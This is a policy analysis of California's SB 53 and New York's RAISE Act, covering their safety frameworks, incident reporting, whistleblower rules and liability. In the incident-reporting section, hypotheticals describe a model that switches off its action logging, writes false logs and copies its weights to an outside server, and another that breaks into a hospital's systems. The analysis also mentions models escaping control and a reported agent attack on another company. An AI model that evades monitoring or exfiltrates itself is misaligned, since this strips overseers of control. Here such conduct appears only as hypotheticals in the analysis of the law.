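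The July drafts would have given outsiders more to check by requiring developers to describe their testing procedures, the actions they would take at each threshold, and the degree to which outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The enacted wording makes a general description easier to defend. This weakens the duty to comply, because a company can hardly break a sufficiently vague promise. The audits would have exposed that problem by requiring auditors to point out unclear passages.

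Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". If a developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The developer does not need official approval, the law does not forbid changes that weaken a framework, and the new version can take effect before it is published. Still, the rule makes it harder to abandon a commitment quietly, because the developer must publish its reasons, and these cannot lawfully be materially misleading about how it manages catastrophic risk.

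### Transparency reports and redactions

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report is more a product description than a safety assessment. It lists the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

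Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put these in a model card or system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a release. The law may change little at first for companies with thorough system cards, but it prevents them from publishing the card weeks after the model, or not at all.

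The summaries contain less than the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had wanted. Its version would have required developers to disclose how much access outside evaluators had before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the company had placed on their work or public statements. Those details help readers judge an evaluation. Without that requirement, a company can report that an outside group tested its model and omit, for example, that the group had only two days and needed permission to publish.

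"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that uses a powerful model only for its own work therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it, but its framework must cover internal use.

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 gives the attorney general no right to see the full document on request, so it offers no routine way to check whether a company has redacted too much.

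### False statements and enforcement

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents that the law requires, so it could apply to a blog post or an executive's interview as well as a system card.

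The good-faith exception covers a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed a model was safe but had ignored test results suggesting otherwise could fail the reasonableness test. The rule business groups preferred would have protected that executive unless the state could prove intent or recklessness.

This rule lets the state challenge the contents of a disclosure, which matters because the law requires no audits. However, it only works if someone discovers the falsehood. The evidence would likely come from employees, outside researchers who test the released model, or the company's own later disclosures.

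Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the confidential summaries about internal use, but it does not approve frameworks or models. SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place, as SB 1047 would have done. The legislature found that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but SB 53 imposes no duty to do so.

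### Local, state and federal rules

SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not require the audits that the legislature removed from the bill. The legislature can still add duties later. The bill's final rewrite added this provision, along with two others on how the law adapts.

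SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. It can only recommend changes, so the thresholds stay the same until the legislature passes another bill. The working group had wanted thresholds that officials could readily update, and both SB 1047 and the July drafts of SB 53 had given a state body the power to update them.

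The second allows federal rules to replace California's, but only for reporting critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to do so. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California against a company that chose to rely on it. California would still require frameworks and transparency reports unless Congress preempted the law.

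### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

The table below compares the main duties in the two texts. "Weakened" means SB 53 covers the same subject but requires less of developers or gives the state less power.

SB 1047's ban on dangerous models would also have covered a company's internal use of them. SB 53 has no such ban. Its regular summaries inform officials about models the public may never see, which SB 1047 would not have done on a regular schedule, but they do not give officials the power to stop a company from using those models.

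| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write it before training, in enough detail for outsiders to check compliance; implement it and publish a redacted copy | Publish and comply with a framework describing the developer's approach to ten topics | Weakened |
| Yearly review of the framework | Required | Required | Kept |
| Cybersecurity | Protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights, and follow that description | Weakened |
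| Full shutdown | Be able to stop every copy under the developer's control | No duty | Dropped |
| Risk assessment before release | Assess critical harms and record tests so that third parties can repeat them | Publish summaries of the assessments made under the framework | Weakened |
| Reasonable care | Take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards | No general duty | Dropped |
| Ban on release or use | Do not release or use a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | Dropped |
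| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No audit; disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Dropped |
| Signed compliance statement | From a senior executive, every year | No statement | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Weakened |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents | Weakened |
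| Checks on customers by cluster operators | Required for customers able to train a covered model | No duty | Dropped |
| State enforcement | Fines tied to training cost, injunctions and damages | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Updates to thresholds | A state agency revises the compute thresholds | A state department recommends changes to the legislature | Weakened |
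| Public report with each new model | No separate report | Required before or at release | New |
| Regular reports on internal use | No regular reports | Confidential summaries, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | New |
| False or misleading statements | No general ban | Banned, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | New |

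## How did New York's RAISE Act change before it became final?

New York's legislature passed a bill that resembled California's SB 1047 more than SB 53, but the final law largely uses SB 53's wording. Both houses passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. Governor Hochul signed it unchanged on December 19, on condition that legislators rewrite it. The changes she negotiated appear only in the chapter amendment, S 8828, which became law on March 27, 2026.

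### What legislators dropped before the vote

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill. The version Gounardes introduced in March, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a yearly independent audit and protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm.

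Legislators removed the audit and whistleblower provisions before the June vote. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) mentions concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits. It also quotes Bores, whose office believed that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct addressed by the whistleblower provision.

The act Governor Hochul signed in December contained neither the audits nor the employee protections, though later accounts often blame her for their removal. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), for example, lists both among the provisions the chapter amendment removed. The California Assembly committee that proposed audits for SB 53 in July 2025 made a similar mistake when it cited the newly passed RAISE Act as including them.

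### The release ban

The New York State Legislature's June text kept a provision that SB 53 never had, which barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A separate clause required developers to put appropriate safeguards against such a risk in place before deployment.

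Several other provisions supported the ban. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. The attorney general could ask to see the safety protocol, redacted only where federal law required it, and could seek an injunction.

The bill did not define "unreasonable" and, unlike SB 1047, did not list relevant considerations. A developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgment, but a court would have made the final decision. Commentators disagreed about who would have judged the risk, and the text supports neither of the following readings. MultiState described a ban on models that the developer itself determined to be too dangerous, while Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide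 the question.

Most of the June bill's provisions concerned documents. MultiState called it primarily a transparency bill, and *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading published while the bill awaited Hochul's decision, called it "centrally a transparency bill". But its ban and safeguards clause were the only provisions that would have let the state act against a developer that had honestly described a dangerous model and released it anyway.

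### How the ban disappeared

New York's legislature traditionally waits for the governor to request a bill before sending it to her, so Hochul could take until the end of the year. She could also ask for a chapter amendment. MultiState explains that in this procedure, the governor and legislative leaders agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes the changes as a second bill. No formal rule requires the legislature to pass the agreed changes, but no legislature has broken such an agreement. Hochul had used chapter amendments on roughly one bill in seven.

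*Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (Route Fifty, 2025) reports that Governor Hochul opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53 and treated it as her best offer. Legislators would not accept it, and the talks seemed stuck for a time. The December deal restored several stricter provisions but left out the release ban. Route Fifty reported that developers would instead have to give a warning in their safety plans. The final requirement is weaker: developers must describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model.

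The ban still became law on December 19, because Hochul signed the June text unchanged. The amendment was introduced on January 6 and passed its second chamber on March 11, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one.

Read literally, the original act's release ban was in force for eight days. The act was to take effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after it became law. The legislature delivered the amendment to Hochul on March 20, according to the action history in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and she signed it a week later. The amendment postponed the original act to January 1, 2027, the same day its repeal takes effect, so the ban will not apply again.

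### The governor's reasons and the lobbying

Hochul wrote in her approval message that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This criticism applies to the release ban and the safeguards clause, which depended on the words "unreasonable" and "appropriate". It applies less well to the safety protocols, since the June bill already required developers to describe their testing procedures in detail.

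In her public statement, Hochul gave a different reason. She said the law would build on California's and create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Legislators could have addressed a concern about vagueness by defining unreasonable risk more precisely, but if the aim was to match California, they would have had to drop the ban however they defined the term.

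The industry also argued for uniformity. Axios reports that technology lobbyists negotiated changes to bring the bill closer to SB 53, saying that companies needed certainty. The sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), claims that opponents spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill, but it doesn't name any companies or break down the spending. Berman and Oberfield write that companies pressed their views aggressively and that Hochul pushed for lower fines. Attempts to extend the deadline for incident reports to as many as 15 days failed. The companies clearly influenced the result, though Hochul may have wanted a text like California's for her own reasons.

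### Thresholds, harms and incidents

The table follows the main provisions through the bill's history, with the June bill and the December act in one column.

| Provision | Introduced March 2025 | Passed June 2025 and signed December 2025 | Chapter amendment, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or a smaller model distilled from one | The same, but a distilled model counts only if it cost more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
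| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training frontier models, at least one of which cost over $5 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition of harm | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50, in a single incident |
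| Ban on unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5 and 15 percent of training compute costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

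New York's switch from a computing-cost test to a revenue test created the same gap as in SB 53 for well-funded laboratories with little revenue. Route Fifty notes that the original test would also have covered companies in China and elsewhere that tend to have lower revenue. The new definition of a frontier model is broader in one respect, because it has no minimum cost.

The amendment also dropped the rule on distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. MultiState gave OpenAI's o3-mini as an example of a distilled model and noted that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. The rule mattered mainly for the smaller models that large laboratories sell alongside their flagships. It would not have covered a company whose only frontier model was a $6 million copy, because the act applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million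 in total on frontier models.

The final law's definition of harm is broader than the June bill's in some ways and narrower in others. The June bill's "critical harm" covered weapons of mass destruction and serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. Harm that a person did with a model counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the person's actions were foreseeable as a probable consequence of that conduct, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm. The final law's "catastrophic risk", which follows SB 53, has a lower casualty threshold and adds models that escape their developers' control. But it requires all the harm to come from one incident and covers a shorter list of crimes. The larger change is that the definition now determines what a company must write about, instead of limiting what it can release.

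The final law kept the June bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but greatly narrowed which incidents count. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or has facts supporting a reasonable belief that it has. Under the June bill, developers would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, an unauthorized use or a critical failure of controls whenever it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, as in California, theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's most dangerous model, the developer could therefore wait to tell the state until somebody was hurt, whereas the June bill would have required a report within 72 hours.

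The final law requires all frontier developers to report incidents, while the June bill required only large developers to do so. As in California, only large developers face civil penalties for failing to report.

None of the texts that became law includes dedicated whistleblower protections. The final act leaves other legal duties and remedies intact, so employees can still rely on the Labor Law that Bores mentioned. However, New York lacks the specific protections and anonymous internal channel that California requires.

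### The new office

New York's main addition to California's model is a regulator. The chapter amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, creates an office to implement the law within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Cooley notes that the department already handles reports of cyber incidents and is an active regulator. The office receives the incident reports and the confidential summaries about internal use of models. It may share them with other agencies and must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue for the main penalties.

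A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The statement names the company, its offices and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 percent. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

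The registration requirement is the only rule in the final law that can bar a company from operating a model. A company meets it by filing a statement and paying, and nothing in the law lets the office reject a statement because a model is dangerous. After a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement. That is about $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Wiley reads the attorney general's larger penalties as also covering a missing statement.

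Developers also pay for the office. The department divides the office's costs among them in proportional shares, but the law does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else.

From January 2028, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the law. The sponsors said in their press release that the office will publish this report, but the law only requires the office to send it to the governor and legislative leaders.

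### Why rulemaking could matter most

The office may issue regulations to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Cooley found no similar power in SB 53, which leaves changes to the legislature.

This power could make a small difference in wording between the two laws matter. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they "approach" each topic in their frameworks, while New York's law requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. Morrison Foerster treats the two requirements as identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and without further guidance a company might reasonably do the same. A regulation could require developers to describe, for example, the tests they run at each capability threshold and the result that would trigger a safeguard. Since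 developers must comply with their own frameworks, more precise descriptions would also be easier to enforce.

Rules could also restore part of what the amendment removed. The law lists sending frameworks to the office as a possible requirement, which might let officials see passages that companies redact for the public. The office could arguably ask for reports of stolen model weights even when nobody has been injured. The effect could extend beyond New York, because the law covers any frontier model operating even partly in the state, and a company has little reason to write a vaguer framework for everyone else.

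The power has limits. The phrase "may consider" does not require the office to act, and a court might read it narrowly. Additional reporting or publication requirements could not restore the release ban, and probably could not force developers to hire auditors. Only the legislature can change the thresholds and fines, because they are in the statute. The office also reports to the superintendent of financial services, so a governor who dislikes the law could choose a superintendent who would leave the power unused.

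### The sponsors' verdicts

Both sponsors claimed victory in December. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". But Berman and Oberfield wrote a few days after the signing that the law did not go substantively further than California's.

Gounardes's claim holds for oversight, the deadline for incident reports and the fines for repeated violations, but not for whistleblowers. Bores is right that another state could add to SB 53, but the negotiation also supports CSIS's suggestion of a lock-in effect. New York's legislature had passed a release ban before SB 53 became law. Once SB 53 was law, the governor could offer its text as the starting point, and the sponsors had to bargain for each addition.

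### Preparing for January 2027

The new law has no enforcement record as of December 2026 because it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The office needs a form for disclosure statements, a way for developers and the public to report incidents, and a secure channel for the confidential summaries. The amendment sets no staffing level and no deadline for regulations.

It also makes the new office's powers take effect on the same day as the developers' duties. Most of those duties apply whether or not the office has issued rules, so companies may have to publish their first New York frameworks before any regulation specifies how much detail is enough. Companies that already comply with SB 53 will have most of the material ready. Their main new tasks are to register, disclose their owners, pay their share of the office's costs and report incidents within three days instead of fifteen.

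## What do incident reports and whistleblowers tell the states?

Developers write their own frameworks and transparency reports, so these documents mostly show what a company was willing to disclose. SB 53 also gives California reports of critical safety incidents, confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and disclosures by employees. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports and internal-use summaries too, but it leaves employee disclosures to the state's general labor law.

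### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires a developer to report an event only if it fits one of four descriptions. The table follows the enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Event | Harm needed before the developer has to report |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them | Death or bodily injury |
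| A catastrophic risk materializes | On the most natural reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| People lose control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

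A developer must report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, if even one person is injured. Financial damage counts only if it exceeds $1 billion, excluding any fall in the value of a company's shares. If criminals stole a model and used it to take $900 million from banks without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to tell the state.

Deception by a model is the only event that a developer must report before any harm has occurred. The definition excludes what happens in tests designed to provoke deception, which developers often run. This exclusion is narrower than Mission Local suggested in September 2026, when it described reportable incidents as ones "that happen outside of an evaluation". For example, the exclusion would not apply if a model tampered with its developer's monitoring during a test of its chemistry knowledge, because that test was not designed to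 provoke deception.

Suppose a developer uses a powerful unreleased model to maintain its own software. The model switches off the program that records its actions, writes false log entries to hide this, and copies its weights to a rented server outside the company. An engineer notices the next day, and staff delete the copy before it has done anything. Under the definition, the developer would very probably have to report this near miss, because the model deceived it during ordinary work and escaped its control, which is one of the listed routes to catastrophe.

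Suppose a developer is testing how well a model finds security flaws. Because of a configuration mistake, the model reaches the internet, breaks into a hospital's systems and cuts the power. The backup generators start in time and no patient is harmed. The model hid nothing from its developer. SB 53 would not require the developer to report this incident, but it would if a single patient had been injured.

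Only the copying of the model is reportable, although the power cut at the hospital came closer to killing someone. Singling out deception makes some sense, since a model that deceives its developer may be doing other things that nobody has noticed. But an official trying to prevent the next accident would surely want to know about the power cut too.

The duty also depends on what the developer finds out. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they identify incidents, but it sets no minimum level of monitoring, so a company that monitors its models poorly may never have anything to report. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI's definition of such incidents included conduct that could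 bypass another company's security controls and expose confidential information, even if no one was injured.

A September 2025 California State Assembly analysis described the reporting channel as a way to track "severe or high-risk events", but the enacted definition mostly covers events that are already severe. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended this limit to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That concern is reasonable, since the office has to read whatever companies send it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) advise California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, as one of the early choices that will shape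 the system for years. Triage would matter much more under a broader definition, because the present one leaves the office with very little to sort.

### Deadlines and secrecy

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report as it learns more. New York will allow only 72 hours, and developers will report to the new office in its Department of Financial Services.

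A developer in California must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That authority may be the police instead of the Office of Emergency Services. The rule is of limited use as an early warning because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that, except in cases of deception, some harm must usually have happened before an event qualifies. In the hospital example, SB 53 would not have required the developer to alert anyone while the power was off.

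Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Journalists and researchers cannot obtain any of these reports through the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. The legislature exempted the reports because it found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. For example, a report might describe a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed. CalMatters (2025) noted that the AI law's transparency measures therefore do not give the public full visibility.

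The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Starting January 1, 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

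### Summaries of the risks from internal use

A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports to the office in writing. These summaries may be the only regular information that any state official receives about models that a company never releases or uses for months before release.

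The summaries are limited as evidence. SB 53 does not specify what they must contain, and it does not expressly allow the office to demand the assessment behind a summary. It also has no procedure for the office to reject a developer's schedule. The attorney general could still argue in court that a schedule was unreasonable or a summary materially misleading, but would first need some reason to suspect either problem.

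A developer can't avoid the duty by never assessing the risk from internal use, because its framework must cover that risk and the developer must follow its framework. But if the framework provides for only a brief annual assessment, the office may receive only a brief summary each year.

Secrecy rules are stricter for internal-use summaries than for incident reports. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The provision that lets officials share incident reports with the legislature does not mention the summaries, and the yearly public figures will cover only incidents. Legislators deciding whether to regulate internal use more tightly may therefore have no clear way to see the state's best evidence about it.

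### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

Employees can disclose problems that their company has kept out of its reports or has not recognized. SB 53 gives its new protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this definition might cover only a company's safety team or might include anyone with some responsibility for information security, and that a court may have to decide.

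A drafting difference supports the broader reading. Under the Labor Code, which contains the whistleblower rules, a theft of model weights that causes any loss of property counts as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. Security engineers routinely guard against such thefts.

Covered employees may disclose information that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The danger can come from one of the developer's smaller models as well as a frontier model. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information but does not have to prove it.

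The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or the public, and LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. Employees can also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except those a report accuses. These rules make it harder for one manager to suppress a complaint. However, SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who complained, which may be easy if only a small team can use the channel.

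An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. The court can stop the retaliation while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins. LawAI notes that the state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002 percent of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. Having to pay the employee damages is a more serious deterrent.

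### Did the September amendments make the protection illusory?

The Governor of California's signing announcement (2025) described SB 53 as protecting whistleblowers who disclose "significant health and safety risks". In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press argued that the law gave a misleading impression of broad protection. It attributed this to amendments made between September 2 and 5, in the last weeks before passage. Earlier drafts had covered contractors, board members and every employee, but the final text covered only people in particular safety roles and set a much higher threshold for the dangers they could report.

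Some early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, told the paper that the narrower scope was concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, said an employee would now need a "crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise. He said that AI companies had warned that employees might reveal trade secrets, and that protecting too many people might lead to more misuse of the protections. Senator Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, but maintained that the law was new in protecting people who report dangerous but legal practices. The Public Press wrote that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already did this, and also protected contractors.

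Under SB 53, a safety researcher can report a catastrophic risk before any harm has occurred. The paper's most serious criticism, that the law protects most warnings only after harm, is a misreading of the text. The definition of a critical safety incident does generally require harm, but in the whistleblower rules it only helps determine who is a covered employee. The rule on what those employees may disclose refers to a danger, which need not have caused harm yet. Wiener was right when he told the paper he thought the protection applied "before or after".

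The high threshold is a better reason for criticism. A safety researcher who expects a model to contribute to 40 deaths has no protection for warning about that danger unless the company is also breaking the law. The same applies to warnings about a large cyberattack that a person would direct step by step, because the definition of catastrophic risk omits such attacks. LawAI worries that employees who cannot calculate the scale of a new risk will stay silent.

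Employees outside the safety team have more protection than the Public Press suggested, because California's general whistleblower law still applies to them. That law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or within the company. LawAI has argued that an AI whistleblower law covering only legal violations would largely duplicate it. But SB 53 made the general law more useful by imposing new legal duties on developers. Since January 2026, any employee in California has been protected when reporting a developer they reasonably believe has ignored its framework, hidden a reportable incident or misled the public about catastrophic risk.

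If a company's framework promises biological testing before every release and the company skips it, a salesperson and a safety researcher who learn of this can both safely tell the attorney general. If the framework makes no such promise and the company releases a model that both employees believe could help kill thousands, only the safety researcher is protected for reporting the danger. Companies often hire outside contractors to test their models, but a contractor who discovered either problem would generally have no protection. Vague frameworks therefore weaken whistleblowing as well as enforcement, because they leave fewer violations for ordinary employees to report.

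New York's general whistleblower law is broader in some of these respects, according to LawAI. It protects contractors, and it covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without requiring 50 potential victims. Assemblyman Bores's decision to rely on it therefore left whistleblowers with more protection than the missing whistleblower section might suggest.

Protecting an employee who speaks up doesn't ensure that anyone can act on the warning. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no legal violation, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a company change its behavior. SB 1047's release ban would have let the attorney general go to court over such a warning.

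### The record since January 2026

California's Office of Emergency Services has opened a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. The public guidance on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page mostly quotes the law and does not explain when deception shows "materially increased" risk or how much detail a summary should include.

Nobody outside the state government appears to know how many reports the office has received or how many people are available to assess them. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined the office, but one appointment is little evidence of its capacity. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, a deputy director of the office said that an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, Hugging Face, "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's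 privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

There is no public count of whistleblower reports either, but many employees have raised their concerns openly. Mission Local reported in September that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over safety. SB 53's whistleblower rules do not protect either kind of public statement.

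The first official figures are due by January 1, 2027, the deadline for California's yearly incident summary listed in California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The attorney general must produce a similar summary of reports from covered employees by the same date, but it need not include reports that other employees make under the general whistleblower law.

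These summaries may contain very little. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, so even an anonymized description could identify the company involved. A count of zero incidents would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing met the definition, that companies missed an incident that did, or that they noticed one and illegally failed to report it.

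In September 2026 Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, include broader incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would also cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which the current internal-use summaries can omit. The shorter deadline would be stricter than New York's, but it would make little difference unless legislators also widened the definition of an incident. All of these changes need new legislation, which lawmakers can introduce from December 7.

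## What is lost without liability and pre-deployment duties?

Broader and faster incident reports would give California more information about dangerous models but would not stop a developer from releasing one. Under SB 53, a developer that finds its new model gives expert-level help in making a pathogen may still release it, unless the developer has committed in its own framework to withhold such a model. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop the release.

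### The case for calling it a retreat

The developer in this example collects the revenue from its model, but most of the people an epidemic would harm have no connection to the company. Suppose that releasing the model now, instead of waiting for better safeguards, is worth $300 million to the company and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost to the public is $1 billion, so society would be better off if the company waited. But the company still gains $300 million by releasing now, unless it has to pay for the risk.

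Publishing the risk assessment changes this calculation only if customers, investors or officials react strongly enough. Customers have good reason to avoid a product that might injure them, but less reason to give up a useful one that might help someone else hurt strangers.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warned that one company's carelessness can weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful. They also pointed out that the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that judge their own models safest, even if that judgment is irrational. Disclosure does little about such overconfidence, because an overconfident company will sincerely publish an overconfident assessment. A pre-deployment duty would require every large developer to take certain precautions, whatever it believed about its own model.

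SB 53 also lacks two SB 1047 provisions meant to stop developers from avoiding liability. The California Legislature's enrolled text of SB 1047 voided contract terms that shifted liability for violations onto a developer's users. It also directed courts to look past the corporate structure of companies that had deliberately and unreasonably organized their affiliates to escape liability, for example by putting their riskiest model in a subsidiary with no money.

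### What ordinary law still covers

Less is lost on liability than it first appears, because tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation, applied to AI developers before SB 53 and still does. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, calls tort liability "ambient" in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* because it exists in the background unless a law removes it, and no law gives software a general exemption.

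SB 53 expressly preserves other legal duties and remedies, and so does New York's final law (New York State Senate, *Duties and obligations*, 2026). But New York bars private lawsuits for violations of the act itself and lets developers argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026).

Negligence is the most important part of tort law here. It requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, a duty codified in section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code. In an example from Van der Merwe and his coauthors, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The company could owe compensation even though it never released the model. SB 53 would probably not require an incident report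 unless somebody was hurt or the damage exceeded $1 billion.

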